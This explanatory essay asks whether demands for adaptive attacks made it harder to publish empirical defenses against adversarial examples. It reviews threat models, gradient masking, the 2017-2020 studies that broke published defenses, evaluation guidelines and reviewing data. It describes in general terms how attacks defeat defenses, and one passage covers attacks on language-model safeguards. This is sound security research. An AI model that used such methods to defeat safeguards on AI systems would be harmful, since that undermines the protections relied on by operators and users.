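# Did Strict Evaluation Standards Discourage Empirical Defenses Against Adversarial Examples?

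## What is an adaptive attack, and what does it test?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, changes to a photograph too faint for a person to see can make a neural network assign it to the wrong class. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses, and since about 2018 their colleagues and reviewers have expected them to report serious attacks designed to defeat the specific defense they propose. This expectation is the adaptive-attack standard. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) complains that a defense now has to be almost perfect to get published, that reviewers suspect weaknesses without evidence, and that researchers lose the motivation to keep working. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) takes the opposite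 view. It says that an evaluation that doesn't try to defeat the specific defense is "fundamentally flawed", and that most papers proposing defenses are shown to be wrong soon after they appear. The dispute involves two separate questions, whether the standard changed what researchers publish and study and whether that change was good, and a person could answer yes to both.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

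No classifier can resist an attacker who may do anything. Such an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would correctly answer "dog". A defense therefore comes with a threat model, a stated set of limits on the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes to the input. Carlini and colleagues count the threat model as part of the defense, because without one no experiment could contradict the defender's claim.

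The attacker may want any wrong answer, or one wrong answer in particular. The usual limit on changes applies to each pixel separately. A digital color image stores a pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, and the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8. Researchers rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1 and write the limit as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the list of all the changes and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the size of the largest. For *RobustBench*, their public leaderboard of defended models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set this limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a limit of 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect such limits, but argue for keeping them because a model that fails under so narrow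 a limit will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

The remaining part is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and the defense. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. If the defense draws random numbers each time it runs, a white-box attacker knows how it draws them but not which ones will come up. The white-box setting follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century. Under this principle, a system may depend on a secret key that its owner can replace, but not on the secrecy of its design.

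Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The quantity everyone would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share for which no allowed change at all produces an error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta \in S}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ one of $n$ test images, $y_i$ its correct class and $S$ the set of allowed changes. The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the minimum means that an image counts as wrong if any allowed change fools the model. Trying every change is impossible, because a CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers, and 17 possible values for each (from 8 below the original to 8 above) give roughly $10^{3780}$ variants of a single picture. No known shortcut works in general, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even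 for networks with a single layer.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Researchers therefore close in on the true figure from two sides. An attack searches for a harmful change, and each image it breaks is certainly broken. The images it fails to break may be safe, or the attack may have looked in the wrong place, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A certificate works from below. It is a proof, for one particular input, that no change within the limit alters the model's output, and the share of inputs that are both correct and certified is a lower bound:

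$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how wide the gap can be. Its ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of images without an attack, and had a certified accuracy of 49% against changes no larger in total than moving a single pixel value by 127. Leaving aside a small chance of sampling error, the classifier's true accuracy against the worst changes of that size lies between those two figures. A good attack could narrow the range by lowering the upper figure, as could a sharper proof by raising the lower one.

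A certified defense is backed by a proof of robustness, while an empirical defense is supported only by the failure of the attacks people have tried. Cohen and colleagues write that the most one can say of an empirical defense is that a specific attack found no adversarial example. Certificates also have weaknesses. Most practical certification methods are conservative, so they may fail to certify an input even when no adversarial example exists near it, and a certificate for one image doesn't cover any other. As of May 2026, neither kind of defense had solved the problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defense that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

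Both camps agree that the burden of proof falls more heavily on defenders. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, observed that an attacker needs only one way past a defense, while the defender must show that there is none. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) complains about this asymmetry because it lets reviewers penalize a defense, but not an attack, for being incomplete. The asymmetry comes from the claims themselves, so no reviewing policy can remove it, but a policy can set how much failed attacking counts as enough. A reviewer who reads "60% robust accuracy" cannot tell from the number whether the defense is good or the attack was poor. Rejecting the paper risks a false rejection, the refusal of a defense that does improve robustness, while accepting it risks publishing a defense that only appears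 to.

The way authors count results can create such an illusion even when every attack works as intended. Suppose a researcher tests a defense on ten images with three attacks.

| Attack | Images it breaks | Accuracy it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 60% |
| C | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 60% |
| Best attack for each image | 1 to 10 | 0% |

A paper that reports the three attacks separately will list 60% for each, and the average is also 60%. But an attacker who has all three programs can run each one on every image and keep whichever result works, so the defense offers no protection against that attacker. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to take the worst case for each image before averaging over the images. Croce and colleagues list averaging over attacks among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

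### Gradient descent, adversarial training and gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers borrow the machinery of training. To train a network, a programmer adjusts its parameters step by step so as to lower the loss, a score for how wrong its answers are. The gradient supplies the direction: for every parameter, it gives the rate at which a small increase would raise or lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and applies the same calculus to the pixels, this time to push the loss up. One step of the usual method, projected gradient descent, looks like this:

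$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the image $x_t$, with the parameters $\theta$ and the correct class $y$ held fixed, and moves each pixel value a small distance $\alpha$ in whichever direction makes the model more wrong. The operation $\Pi$ then pulls any value that has strayed too far back inside the limit. After some tens or thousands of repetitions the attacker checks whether the model's answer has changed. (The name speaks of descent although the loss goes up, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

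Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a defense out of this attack. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as training goes on, and they wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to a given image that increases the loss most. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over images, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing parameters that keep the average low. In practice, training alternates between attacking a batch of images with projected gradient descent and updating the parameters on the altered images.

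If someone could solve the inner problem exactly, a loss close to zero would guarantee robustness. Gradient descent only approximates the solution, so adversarial training is an empirical defense despite the formula. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that the approximation was good. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they ran.

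Attacks by gradient descent depend on the gradient pointing toward adversarial examples. If a defense makes the loss surface flat or jagged, the gradient is no longer a useful guide, and these attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which also gave a way around it. The attacker trains a substitute model with ordinary gradients, finds adversarial examples for it, and uses them on the defended model, which they often fool too.

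Gradient masking can be deliberate or accidental. Rounding the pixel values makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, random noise changes its direction at each step, and a very long chain of computation can make it vanish or explode. Even adversarial training can cause masking if the attack used in training is so weak that the network only learns to make nearby gradients misleading. Masking has recognizable symptoms, and Athalye and colleagues collected several of them. One is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker could ignore the extra information. Another is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient descent missed. A third is that an attack with no limit on changes sometimes fails, even though it could turn the whole image solid gray.

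### Static and adaptive evaluation

A static evaluation tests a defense against attacks chosen in advance and not fitted to it. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, used a toy cipher to show the problem with this. Suppose the only known code shifts each letter by 13 places, and the only known attack shifts it back by 13. A designer who shifts by 14 instead defeats that attack but gains no security, because the attacker will then shift back by 14.

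Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defense and restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defense to stop the attack, that attack becomes static and someone has to devise a new one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found authors testing their own defenses with unchanged attacks that had been adaptive against someone else's. Tramèr and colleagues think the work can't be automated because each defense requires its own tuning.

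The defense "Ensemble everything everywhere" illustrates the difference. It feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, collects predictions from several of the network's inner layers, and merges them by a special rule. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it on CIFAR-10 with the released code and attacked it using only existing techniques. Under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, the model kept 61.8% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. A plain gradient attack with 500 steps lowered this to 54.0%. The team suspected that the merging rule was masking the gradient, so they replaced it with a simple average, searched for adversarial examples on the altered copy, and tried them on the real defense. Accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many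 random draws to cancel the noise lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss function lowered it to 11.3%.

The same team also checked how often the original attack could find adversarial examples that were known to exist. They rebuilt the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the attack on the modified model. The attack found the planted example only 60% of the time, so its failure to find adversarial examples is weak evidence that none exist.

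A faulty attack can also make a defense look weaker than it is. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues' attack had a bug that let the changes grow to ten times the allowed size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's two authors, discovered it. An attack gives a valid upper bound on robustness only if its adversarial examples obey the threat model, so a claimed break needs checking as much as a claimed defense does.

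Language models take text as input, and the attacker usually wants a forbidden answer or action, so papers tend to report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. The distinction between static and adaptive evaluations also applies here. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls an evaluation static when it replays a fixed list of known malicious prompts, and adaptive when the attacker changes strategy to counter the specific defense.

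### Adaptation, access and computing power

Discussions of the standard often assume that an "adaptive" attacker must also have white-box access and unlimited computation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds to the confusion by defining white-box attacks as those by an attacker with full knowledge of the system and saying that this definition includes adaptive attacks.

An attacker's access to a model is separate from whether the attack is adapted to the defense. AutoAttack is largely a white-box package that uses the model's gradients freely, yet the ensemble defense kept 61.8% accuracy against it because nobody had fitted the attack to that defense. An attack can also be adaptive with only black-box access. Suppose an attacker has read that an online service blurs every image before classifying it, but cannot see the service's parameters. The attacker can train a private model,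 add the same blur, find images that fool the combination, and upload them. Athalye and colleagues, whose definition most of the field uses, do not require white-box access either. At minimum, the attacker in their threat model must know the architecture and training method and be able to send queries.

They are stricter about computing power. They call it "not meaningful" to restrict the attacker artificially, say to fewer than several thousand steps, since a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues also give their attackers large resources, but they accept defenses that depend on how much computation an attack requires. Encryption is secure in this sense because breaking it would take more computing than current technology can deliver. A defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break within 24 hours does not qualify.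 In practice, "unlimited" therefore means that researchers may not protect their defense by stopping the attack early. The attacker need not have infinite time. Mądry and colleagues had already compared their attacker, which is limited to using gradients, to the attacker in cryptography, which has limited computing power.

Researchers can accept that attacks must be adaptive and still limit the attacker's access or resources. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of stacked protections for language models, works within a fixed spending limit. All of its numbers come from an attacker who knows the defense being tested, and it names the one defense that it could not attack adaptively within that limit. Much of the objection from Eykholt and colleagues is likewise to giving the attacker direct access to the model and unlimited queries. The owner of an online classifier could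 hide the parameters, cut off any account after a thousand queries, and still test the system against someone who has read exactly how it works.

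## Why did researchers begin to demand adaptive attacks?

The demand grew out of a series of re-evaluations between 2017 and 2020, in which small teams attacked published defenses and found that most of them did not work. The first large re-evaluation tested detectors, which try to recognize adversarial examples and refuse to classify them. Some researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier than making networks classify these inputs correctly, which the field had tried for several years with little success. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tried to defeat all ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose them.

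### The ten detectors of 2017

Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The weakest did not know that a detector existed and attacked only the classifier. The second knew how the defender had trained the detector, but had to train a copy on other data and hope that images that fooled the copy would also fool the original. The strongest knew everything, including the detector's parameters.

Six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers believed even against the weakest attacker, because the designers had tested them on older and cruder attacks. One detector, which read the inner layers of the network, caught 99% of the adversarial examples that simple attacks produced. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. The strongest attacker defeated all ten methods. Five gave no extra robustness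 and three gave a little. The other two made a real difference only on simple images, such as MNIST's small gray pictures of handwritten digits.

One detector passed its original test because of a quirk in the MNIST dataset. It relied on the observation that adversarial digits differ from ordinary ones along directions in which ordinary digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border of the image. Nearly every MNIST digit sits in the middle of a frame whose edge pixels are zero, and standard attacks raise those pixels slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the difference between adversarial and ordinary images did not appear.

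The hardest detector to beat ran the network thirty times, each time with a different random part switched off, and flagged any image on which the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a method that had worked on earlier detectors, but it still caught 60% of their images. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that the defense partly worked. They found that the disagreement score varied too much in scale for gradient descent to follow, so they searched for images that fooled many copies of the network at once, each with a fixed part switched off. This succeeded 98% of the time but required larger changes to the images. On MNIST the changes were almost twice as large as for an unprotected network and began to be visible, while on CIFAR-10 they were five times as large but still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called randomization the most promising direction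 for future work.

They advised researchers to use strong attacks, show that an attacker who knows the defense also fails, report how many ordinary images a detector flags by mistake, test on more than MNIST, and release their code. They admitted that much of this might seem obvious, but said that most of the papers they had examined followed none of it. They could not get the code for seven of the ten methods, even by asking, and had to rebuild those defenses themselves. This leaves some doubt about individual figures, since a rebuilt detector may be weaker than the original.

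### Two studies in early 2018

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) proposed that evaluators ask, before running any experiment, whether their test would find adversarial examples if the model had them. They used "obscurity" to mean the gap between a model's true vulnerability and the vulnerability a particular attack measures. From the designs alone, they suspected four defenses of high obscurity and did not suspect adversarial training. They then ran stronger attacks on all five.

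Their main tool needs no gradient from the defense. The attacker draws a random pattern $v$ of plus and minus ones, with one entry for each pixel value, shifts the image a small distance $c$ along the pattern and then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the two losses:

$$g = \frac{L(x + c\,v) - L(x - c\,v)}{2c}\; v$$

The average of $g$ over many patterns estimates the direction in which the loss rises. Because the shifts have a finite size, the estimate can remain useful where the exact gradient is zero, undefined or erratic. But the method is slower than ordinary gradient descent because it is orders of magnitude less efficient.

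Ordinary gradient descent broke one of the four suspect defenses, a "denoiser" network that cleans each image before the classifier sees it. The denoiser had won a public competition against more than a hundred attackers who did not know which defense they faced. Its designers' white-box test used adversarial examples made for the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and classifier together as one network, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0%.

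Athalye and colleagues published similar conclusions at about the same time. Of the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, they examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine masked their gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

The attacks used a different method against each kind of masking. For a defense that draws random numbers, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. One such defense resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack of this sort as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack and reduced the defense's accuracy to zero. For a defense with a step that has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the image through the real defense but calculates the gradient as if a smoother function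 had replaced that step.

"Thermometer encoding" needed this second treatment. It replaces each pixel value with a string of bits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change to the pixel usually flips none of them. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack. They also reported that a black-box attack lowered accuracy further, to 67%, a symptom of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to lower accuracy to 30%, which is less than adversarial training achieves by itself.

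The two studies had four defenses in common. The table gives each defense's accuracy under the original kind of test, as Uesato and colleagues reproduced it, and its accuracy under each team's attacks. The two teams used different limits on the attacker for ImageNet.

| Defense | Original kind of test | Uesato and colleagues | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which redraws the image to look more typical (CIFAR-10) | 75% | under 10% | 9% |
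| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 36% | under 1% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression (ImageNet) | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 47% | 47% | 47% |

The teams relied on different attack methods, so a mistake by either one is unlikely to explain why the first three defenses collapsed. Against adversarial training (last row), the gradient-free attack of Uesato and colleagues did slightly worse than ordinary gradient descent, leaving 51% accuracy. For only 0.2% of images, it succeeded where gradient descent had failed. This is expected when a defense does not hide its gradients, and it shows that the new attacks did not break every defense.

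The other survivor among the nine was a variant of adversarial training with much weaker results. It kept about 15% accuracy at half the usual limit, where the model of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70%. It survived because its designers had attacked it properly and made only modest claims for it. The partly broken defense redraws handwritten digits with an image generator, and the attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. The count of seven includes a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its designers told Athalye and colleagues they had not intended as a defense.

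### From advice to guidelines

The ICLR study won a best-paper award at ICML 2018, another major conference, and the award came with a second talk. Carlini used it to give advice on evaluation, which he then posted online. He counted more than 200 papers on defenses and said that well over half already stopped attackers who were limited to existing methods, so another defense that did the same would add nothing. He also advised researchers to run at least 1,000 steps of an attack and to start from at least ten random points.

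He later marked the post as out of date and directed readers to the longer guidelines of February 2019. Their nine writers were from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, and included Mądry, whose defense had survived both studies. Carlini and colleagues intended the guidelines for reviewers as well as authors, and sorted about twenty-five headings by how much harm it does to omit each one.

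Omitting an item from the first group can invalidate a paper's claims altogether. Authors should state a precise threat model, attack the complete defense with attacks adapted to it, release code and trained models, report accuracy on unaltered images, and describe the settings of every attack. They should also check the attack itself. For instance, accuracy should fall when the attack is allowed to make larger changes to the image, and if the model still does better than guessing when very large changes are allowed, the attack is faulty.

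The middle group applies to many defenses but not all. It includes trying an attack that uses no gradients, averaging over a defense's random choices, and doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the attack succeeds on more images. The last group, which is optional for most papers, covers looking for a proof of robustness, trying random noise, removing parts of the defense one at a time, and testing on data other than images.

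Carlini and colleagues call the list's items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn readers not to rely on it to decide whether an evaluation is good enough. An ineffective defense could satisfy every item, they say, while some of the strongest defenses, including adversarial training, do not. The first item is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly. Even for the severe flaws, they suggest only that authors who depart from the advice on purpose may wish to justify doing so. They are strict, however, that authors must ask what attack could defeat their own defense and show that every attack that might work fails. They also ask others not to cite the 2017 study as a reason for testing against an attacker unaware of the detector, since the study included such an attacker only to show that some detectors failed even then.

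The guidelines also require attackers who claim to have broken a defense to stay within the limits its designers stated. If the designers claimed robustness to only one kind of change, a successful attack with another kind may be useful research, but it does not refute their claim.

### The thirteen defenses of 2020

A year later Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks had "(rightfully) become the de facto standard". They estimated that the share of defenses whose authors had tried one rose from close to zero in the 2017 study to a third in the ICLR 2018 study and nearly all in their own. Code also became more available. Authors had withheld it for seven of the ten detectors, and four of the nine ICLR defenses had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues wrote. For all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study, code was available publicly or on request.

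These figures are good evidence that researchers changed how they tested defenses, but they are rough because each team chose its defenses differently. The 2017 team took the earliest detection papers, and the 2018 team took every eligible paper from one conference. The 2020 team picked papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS that each illustrated a different idea. "Nearly all" is also slightly too strong, because the case studies name three of the thirteen papers as lacking an explicit analysis of adaptive attacks, so at most ten had one.

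Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, says that he and his three co-authors spent two months on the attacks. The attacks succeeded against all thirteen defenses, using only techniques already in the literature. When the team contacted the defenses' developers, those behind twelve of them replied and confirmed the results.

The evaluation of Mixup Inference, a defense from ICLR 2020, included an adaptive attack, but the attack was too weak. Before classifying an image, the defense makes fifteen blends, each 60% the original and 40% a randomly chosen image, and averages the network's scores over them. Blending shrinks any adversarial change to 60% of its size, and the shift toward a distant image was meant to disrupt what was left. The network had already gone through a form of adversarial training and kept 42.5% accuracy under attack without blending. With blending,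 Mixup Inference reported 63.4% against an attacker unaware of the blending and about 57% against an adaptive one.

Knowing about the defense had helped the attacker so little that Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious. The defense's paper described the adaptive attack in two different ways, so they read the code. The designers had run an attack several times on the same image and then averaged the altered images. But each run had been ineffective, so averaging the results was unlikely to produce a successful attack.

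A gradient attack changes an image in many small steps, and if random blending distorts the gradient at each step, the search goes in the wrong direction before any averaging takes place. The attacker can instead average the gradient over the random blends at every step, before changing the pixels. After fifty such steps, the defended model's accuracy was 43.9%, almost the same as the network's accuracy without the defense. Tramèr and colleagues stopped there because the blending meant each step required a lot of computation, but they thought a longer attack would probably lower the accuracy further.

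Other tests failed for more ordinary reasons. One team trained several networks to disagree with one another and tested the group with a long list of attacks. Many of the attacks were similar, and the gradient attacks ran for only ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack from new starting points and adding one of a different type lowered it to zero. The next table compares this case with four others, all on CIFAR-10. The limit on changes was 8/255 or very close to it, except for the disagreeing networks, where it was 0.01.

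| Defense | Authors' own test | After re-evaluation | Weakness of the authors' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to disagree | 48% | 0% | Too few steps, and steps too small |
| Networks combined by an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradient |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which silences all but the most active units, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Relied on gradients that the defense was designed to destroy |
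| ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% | Did not average the gradient over the random deletions |
| One adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% | Could raise a wrong class's score without changing the answer |

The last two kept a substantial part of their accuracy, so "all thirteen broken" does not mean every one was useless. Tramèr and colleagues said they aimed to show that the original tests were inadequate, and they added that some of the ideas might still have merit in another form. But the last three defenses in the table, which all include adversarial training, ended up less robust than adversarial training alone. A likely reason is that their designers trained with the same kind of weak attack they used for testing, so the networks never learned to resist a strong one.

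### What reviewers made of it

By 2020, the failure of defenses under adaptive attack had become familiar. In the reviews that NeurIPS published of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues, one reviewer's main objection was that "the problem is not new". The reviewer cited the 2017 study, the ICLR 2018 study and the 2019 guidelines, and pointed out that existing techniques had been enough to break most of the thirteen defenses. The same reviewer asked how many of the defenses really needed a hand-made attack, given that Croce and Hein had just published the automated package AutoAttack.

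Another reviewer, a self-described security expert, wrote that defenses at leading conferences "must present a rigorous analysis on any possible attack avenue". The 2019 guidelines include much the same requirement. The reviewer added that the study revealed the low quality of the defense papers that conferences were accepting. These are reviews of an attack paper, so they cannot show how the same people would have treated a new defense, but at least one reviewer had come to regard analysis of every possible attack as a condition of acceptance.

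People who favor strict reviewing see the thirteen results as an argument for more of it. Most of the designers knew they should attack their own defenses, and many made a real effort to do so. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the per-class detectors to hold, and they write that the designers "seemed to have done everything right". If tests of this quality can overstate robustness by 18 percentage points, a reviewer has good reason to ask for better ones.

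The same results count against the standard as reviewers applied it. All thirteen papers had passed review at a major conference, and most contained the adaptive attack that the standard requires. The requirement had changed what authors put in their papers but had not enabled reviewers to tell sound defenses from unsound ones. Someone found the flaw in Mixup Inference only by reading the code, and four specialists needed two months for the thirteen papers, or about four and a half days for each. Few reviewers can spend that long on one submission. A reviewer who can't check the attack may trust every author who reports one, or distrust them all. Eykholt and colleagues complain about this kind of distrust, which isn't based on specific evidence.

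Tramèr and colleagues blamed part of the problem on attackers, themselves included. Earlier attack papers had usually presented only the final, successful attack, without the failed attempts and reasoning that led to it. Designers of new defenses could copy that attack but had no method for devising their own. The 2020 paper therefore describes its failed attempts and ends each case with exercises. If Tramèr and colleagues were right, designers needed training in how to attack more than they needed a stricter rule.

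All thirteen defenses failed, but the team chose them to illustrate different ideas, so neither side can use the study to estimate how often a typical defense of that period would have failed. The study also can't show whether reviewers wrongly rejected any defenses, because it included only accepted ones.

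## Did new empirical defenses become nearly unpublishable?

Leading conferences had accepted all thirteen of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020, and conferences went on accepting new empirical defenses after that. So these papers never became literally unpublishable, but they may have become much harder to publish than other work. Eykholt and colleagues argue that reviewers rejected many of them on suspicion alone, and that researchers who saw this moved to other subjects.

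### How suspicion could end a line of research

According to Eykholt and colleagues, reviewers doubt every new defense because earlier ones were broken. Authors must now show that a defense stops existing attacks and persuade reviewers that it will stop future ones. Otherwise, the defense has to be "too complicated for a reviewer to identify flaws" before the reviews are due.

Authors struggle to answer a reviewer who suspects a weakness but names no attack that would exploit it, because they have nothing specific to test. They can run another experiment, but the reviewer can still imagine an attack they didn't try. Conferences also allow only a short period for replies, and Eykholt and colleagues think authors are unlikely to finish experiments in that time that would satisfy a doubtful reviewer. The paper is then often rejected. Authors who do publish a defense also risk losing the achievement,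 since another team may break the defense later. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that authors lose the motivation to improve their defenses.

If this account is right, defense papers should be accepted less often than other papers submitted to the same conference. Reviewers should often raise doubts about them without naming an attack, and researchers whose defenses are rejected should tend to leave the subject. As evidence, Eykholt and colleagues offer two rejected papers and a count of papers published at two conferences, but no data on whether researchers left.

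### Two rejections at ICLR 2020

ICLR 2020 rejected both papers that Eykholt and colleagues discuss. One of them, *Compressive Recovery Defense* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2020), uses a signal-processing technique called compressive sensing, which reconstructs a signal from incomplete or corrupted measurements, provided that a few large numbers describe most of the signal. Photographs nearly meet this condition once they are broken down into waves of different frequencies. The defense treats the attacker's changes as noise, estimates the large components of the original image, rebuilds the image from them and passes the result to the classifier. Dhaliwal and Hambrook proved limits on the reconstruction error that hold no matter what produced the noise. But a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a correct classification, so the proof alone doesn't show that the classifier is robust.

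Eykholt and colleagues quote a reviewer who considered the method "merely a clever version of gradient masking". The reviewer thought that its discrete operations gave the network no real robustness and only made attacks harder to design. The reviewer named a type of weakness but no attack, so the review fits the complaint. The suspicion was still reasonable, because most of the failed defenses from ICLR 2018 had relied on masked gradients.

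In 2018, NeurIPS had accepted an earlier compressive-sensing defense against attackers who change only a few pixels. In a published review, one reviewer noted that its designers had tested it on known attacks, and called it a "clever use of compressive sensing". Tramèr and colleagues later broke it, along with twelve other defenses, though that doesn't prove that Dhaliwal and Hambrook's version fails too. The two reviews suggest that reviewers had become more demanding by 2020, although different people wrote them about different papers.

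They did publish their paper, but at a less prestigious conference. They presented it at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in July 2020, about seven months after ICLR's decision.

The other rejected paper, *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), proposed a new kind of adversarial training. A second network learned to produce the adversarial examples while the classifier learned to resist them, replacing the usual projected gradient descent attack on each batch of images. The paper reported better results than existing adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

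According to Eykholt and colleagues, a reviewer asked the authors to follow the community's evaluation guidelines and carry out an adaptive evaluation. The authors replied that they had already done so and asked how to design a stronger adaptive attack, but nobody answered. This is the better of the two examples because the authors had tried to meet the standard and the reviewer didn't say what was missing. Their question was also sensible, because the method affects only training. The finished classifier is an ordinary network with no extra component for an attacker to get around, so it isn't obvious how an adaptive attack would differ from a strong gradient attack.

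This paper was also eventually published. An early version, *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (2019), had appeared at an ICLR workshop before the rejection, and Jiang and colleagues (2021) published the full paper at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. Rejection delayed both papers, and each appeared at a different conference from the one that rejected it. Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether either defense works.

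The two rejections show that reviews of this kind occur, but they are weak evidence of how reviewers treated defenses in general, because ICLR rejects most submissions. Ecosyste.ms' *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2020 OpenReview Data* (2019) is a public copy of data from OpenReview, where ICLR posts its submissions and reviews. It lists 2,594 submissions, of which ICLR accepted 687, or 26.5%. If ICLR received between 50 and 100 defenses, as Carlini estimated, and accepted them at the same rate, it would have rejected about 37 to 74 of them.

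k-Winners-Take-All, which is on the same list, is a counterexample. All three reviewers gave it a score of 8, no submission had a higher average, and ICLR selected it for a spotlight presentation. It masked gradients by design, yet in the same year ICLR rejected another defense that a reviewer suspected of masking gradients. k-Winners-Take-All was among the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues then broke. Reviewers at this conference were inconsistent, but they were not uniformly hostile to new defenses.

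### Counting attack papers and defense papers

Eykholt and colleagues also counted papers on evasion, which is what security researchers call attacks that use adversarial examples. They found 21 attack papers and 4 defense papers at two leading security conferences in 2023, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security.

The gap is large, but reviewers may not have caused it. Researchers may have submitted few defenses to these conferences, and the count doesn't include submissions. The count also covers only one year, so it can't show whether the proportion changed after 2018.

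*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* has a larger count, based on the works cited in 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, which are surveys that organize the research on a topic. With duplicates removed, these works include 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 to 1. Another group of surveys has an average of 2.15 attack papers for every defense paper.

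The ratio of attack papers to defense papers was much higher at security venues than at AI venues. Security conferences and journals published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defense papers, a ratio of 2.10 to 1. AI venues published 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12 to 1. The table gives the ratio for individual conferences.

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|---|
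| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
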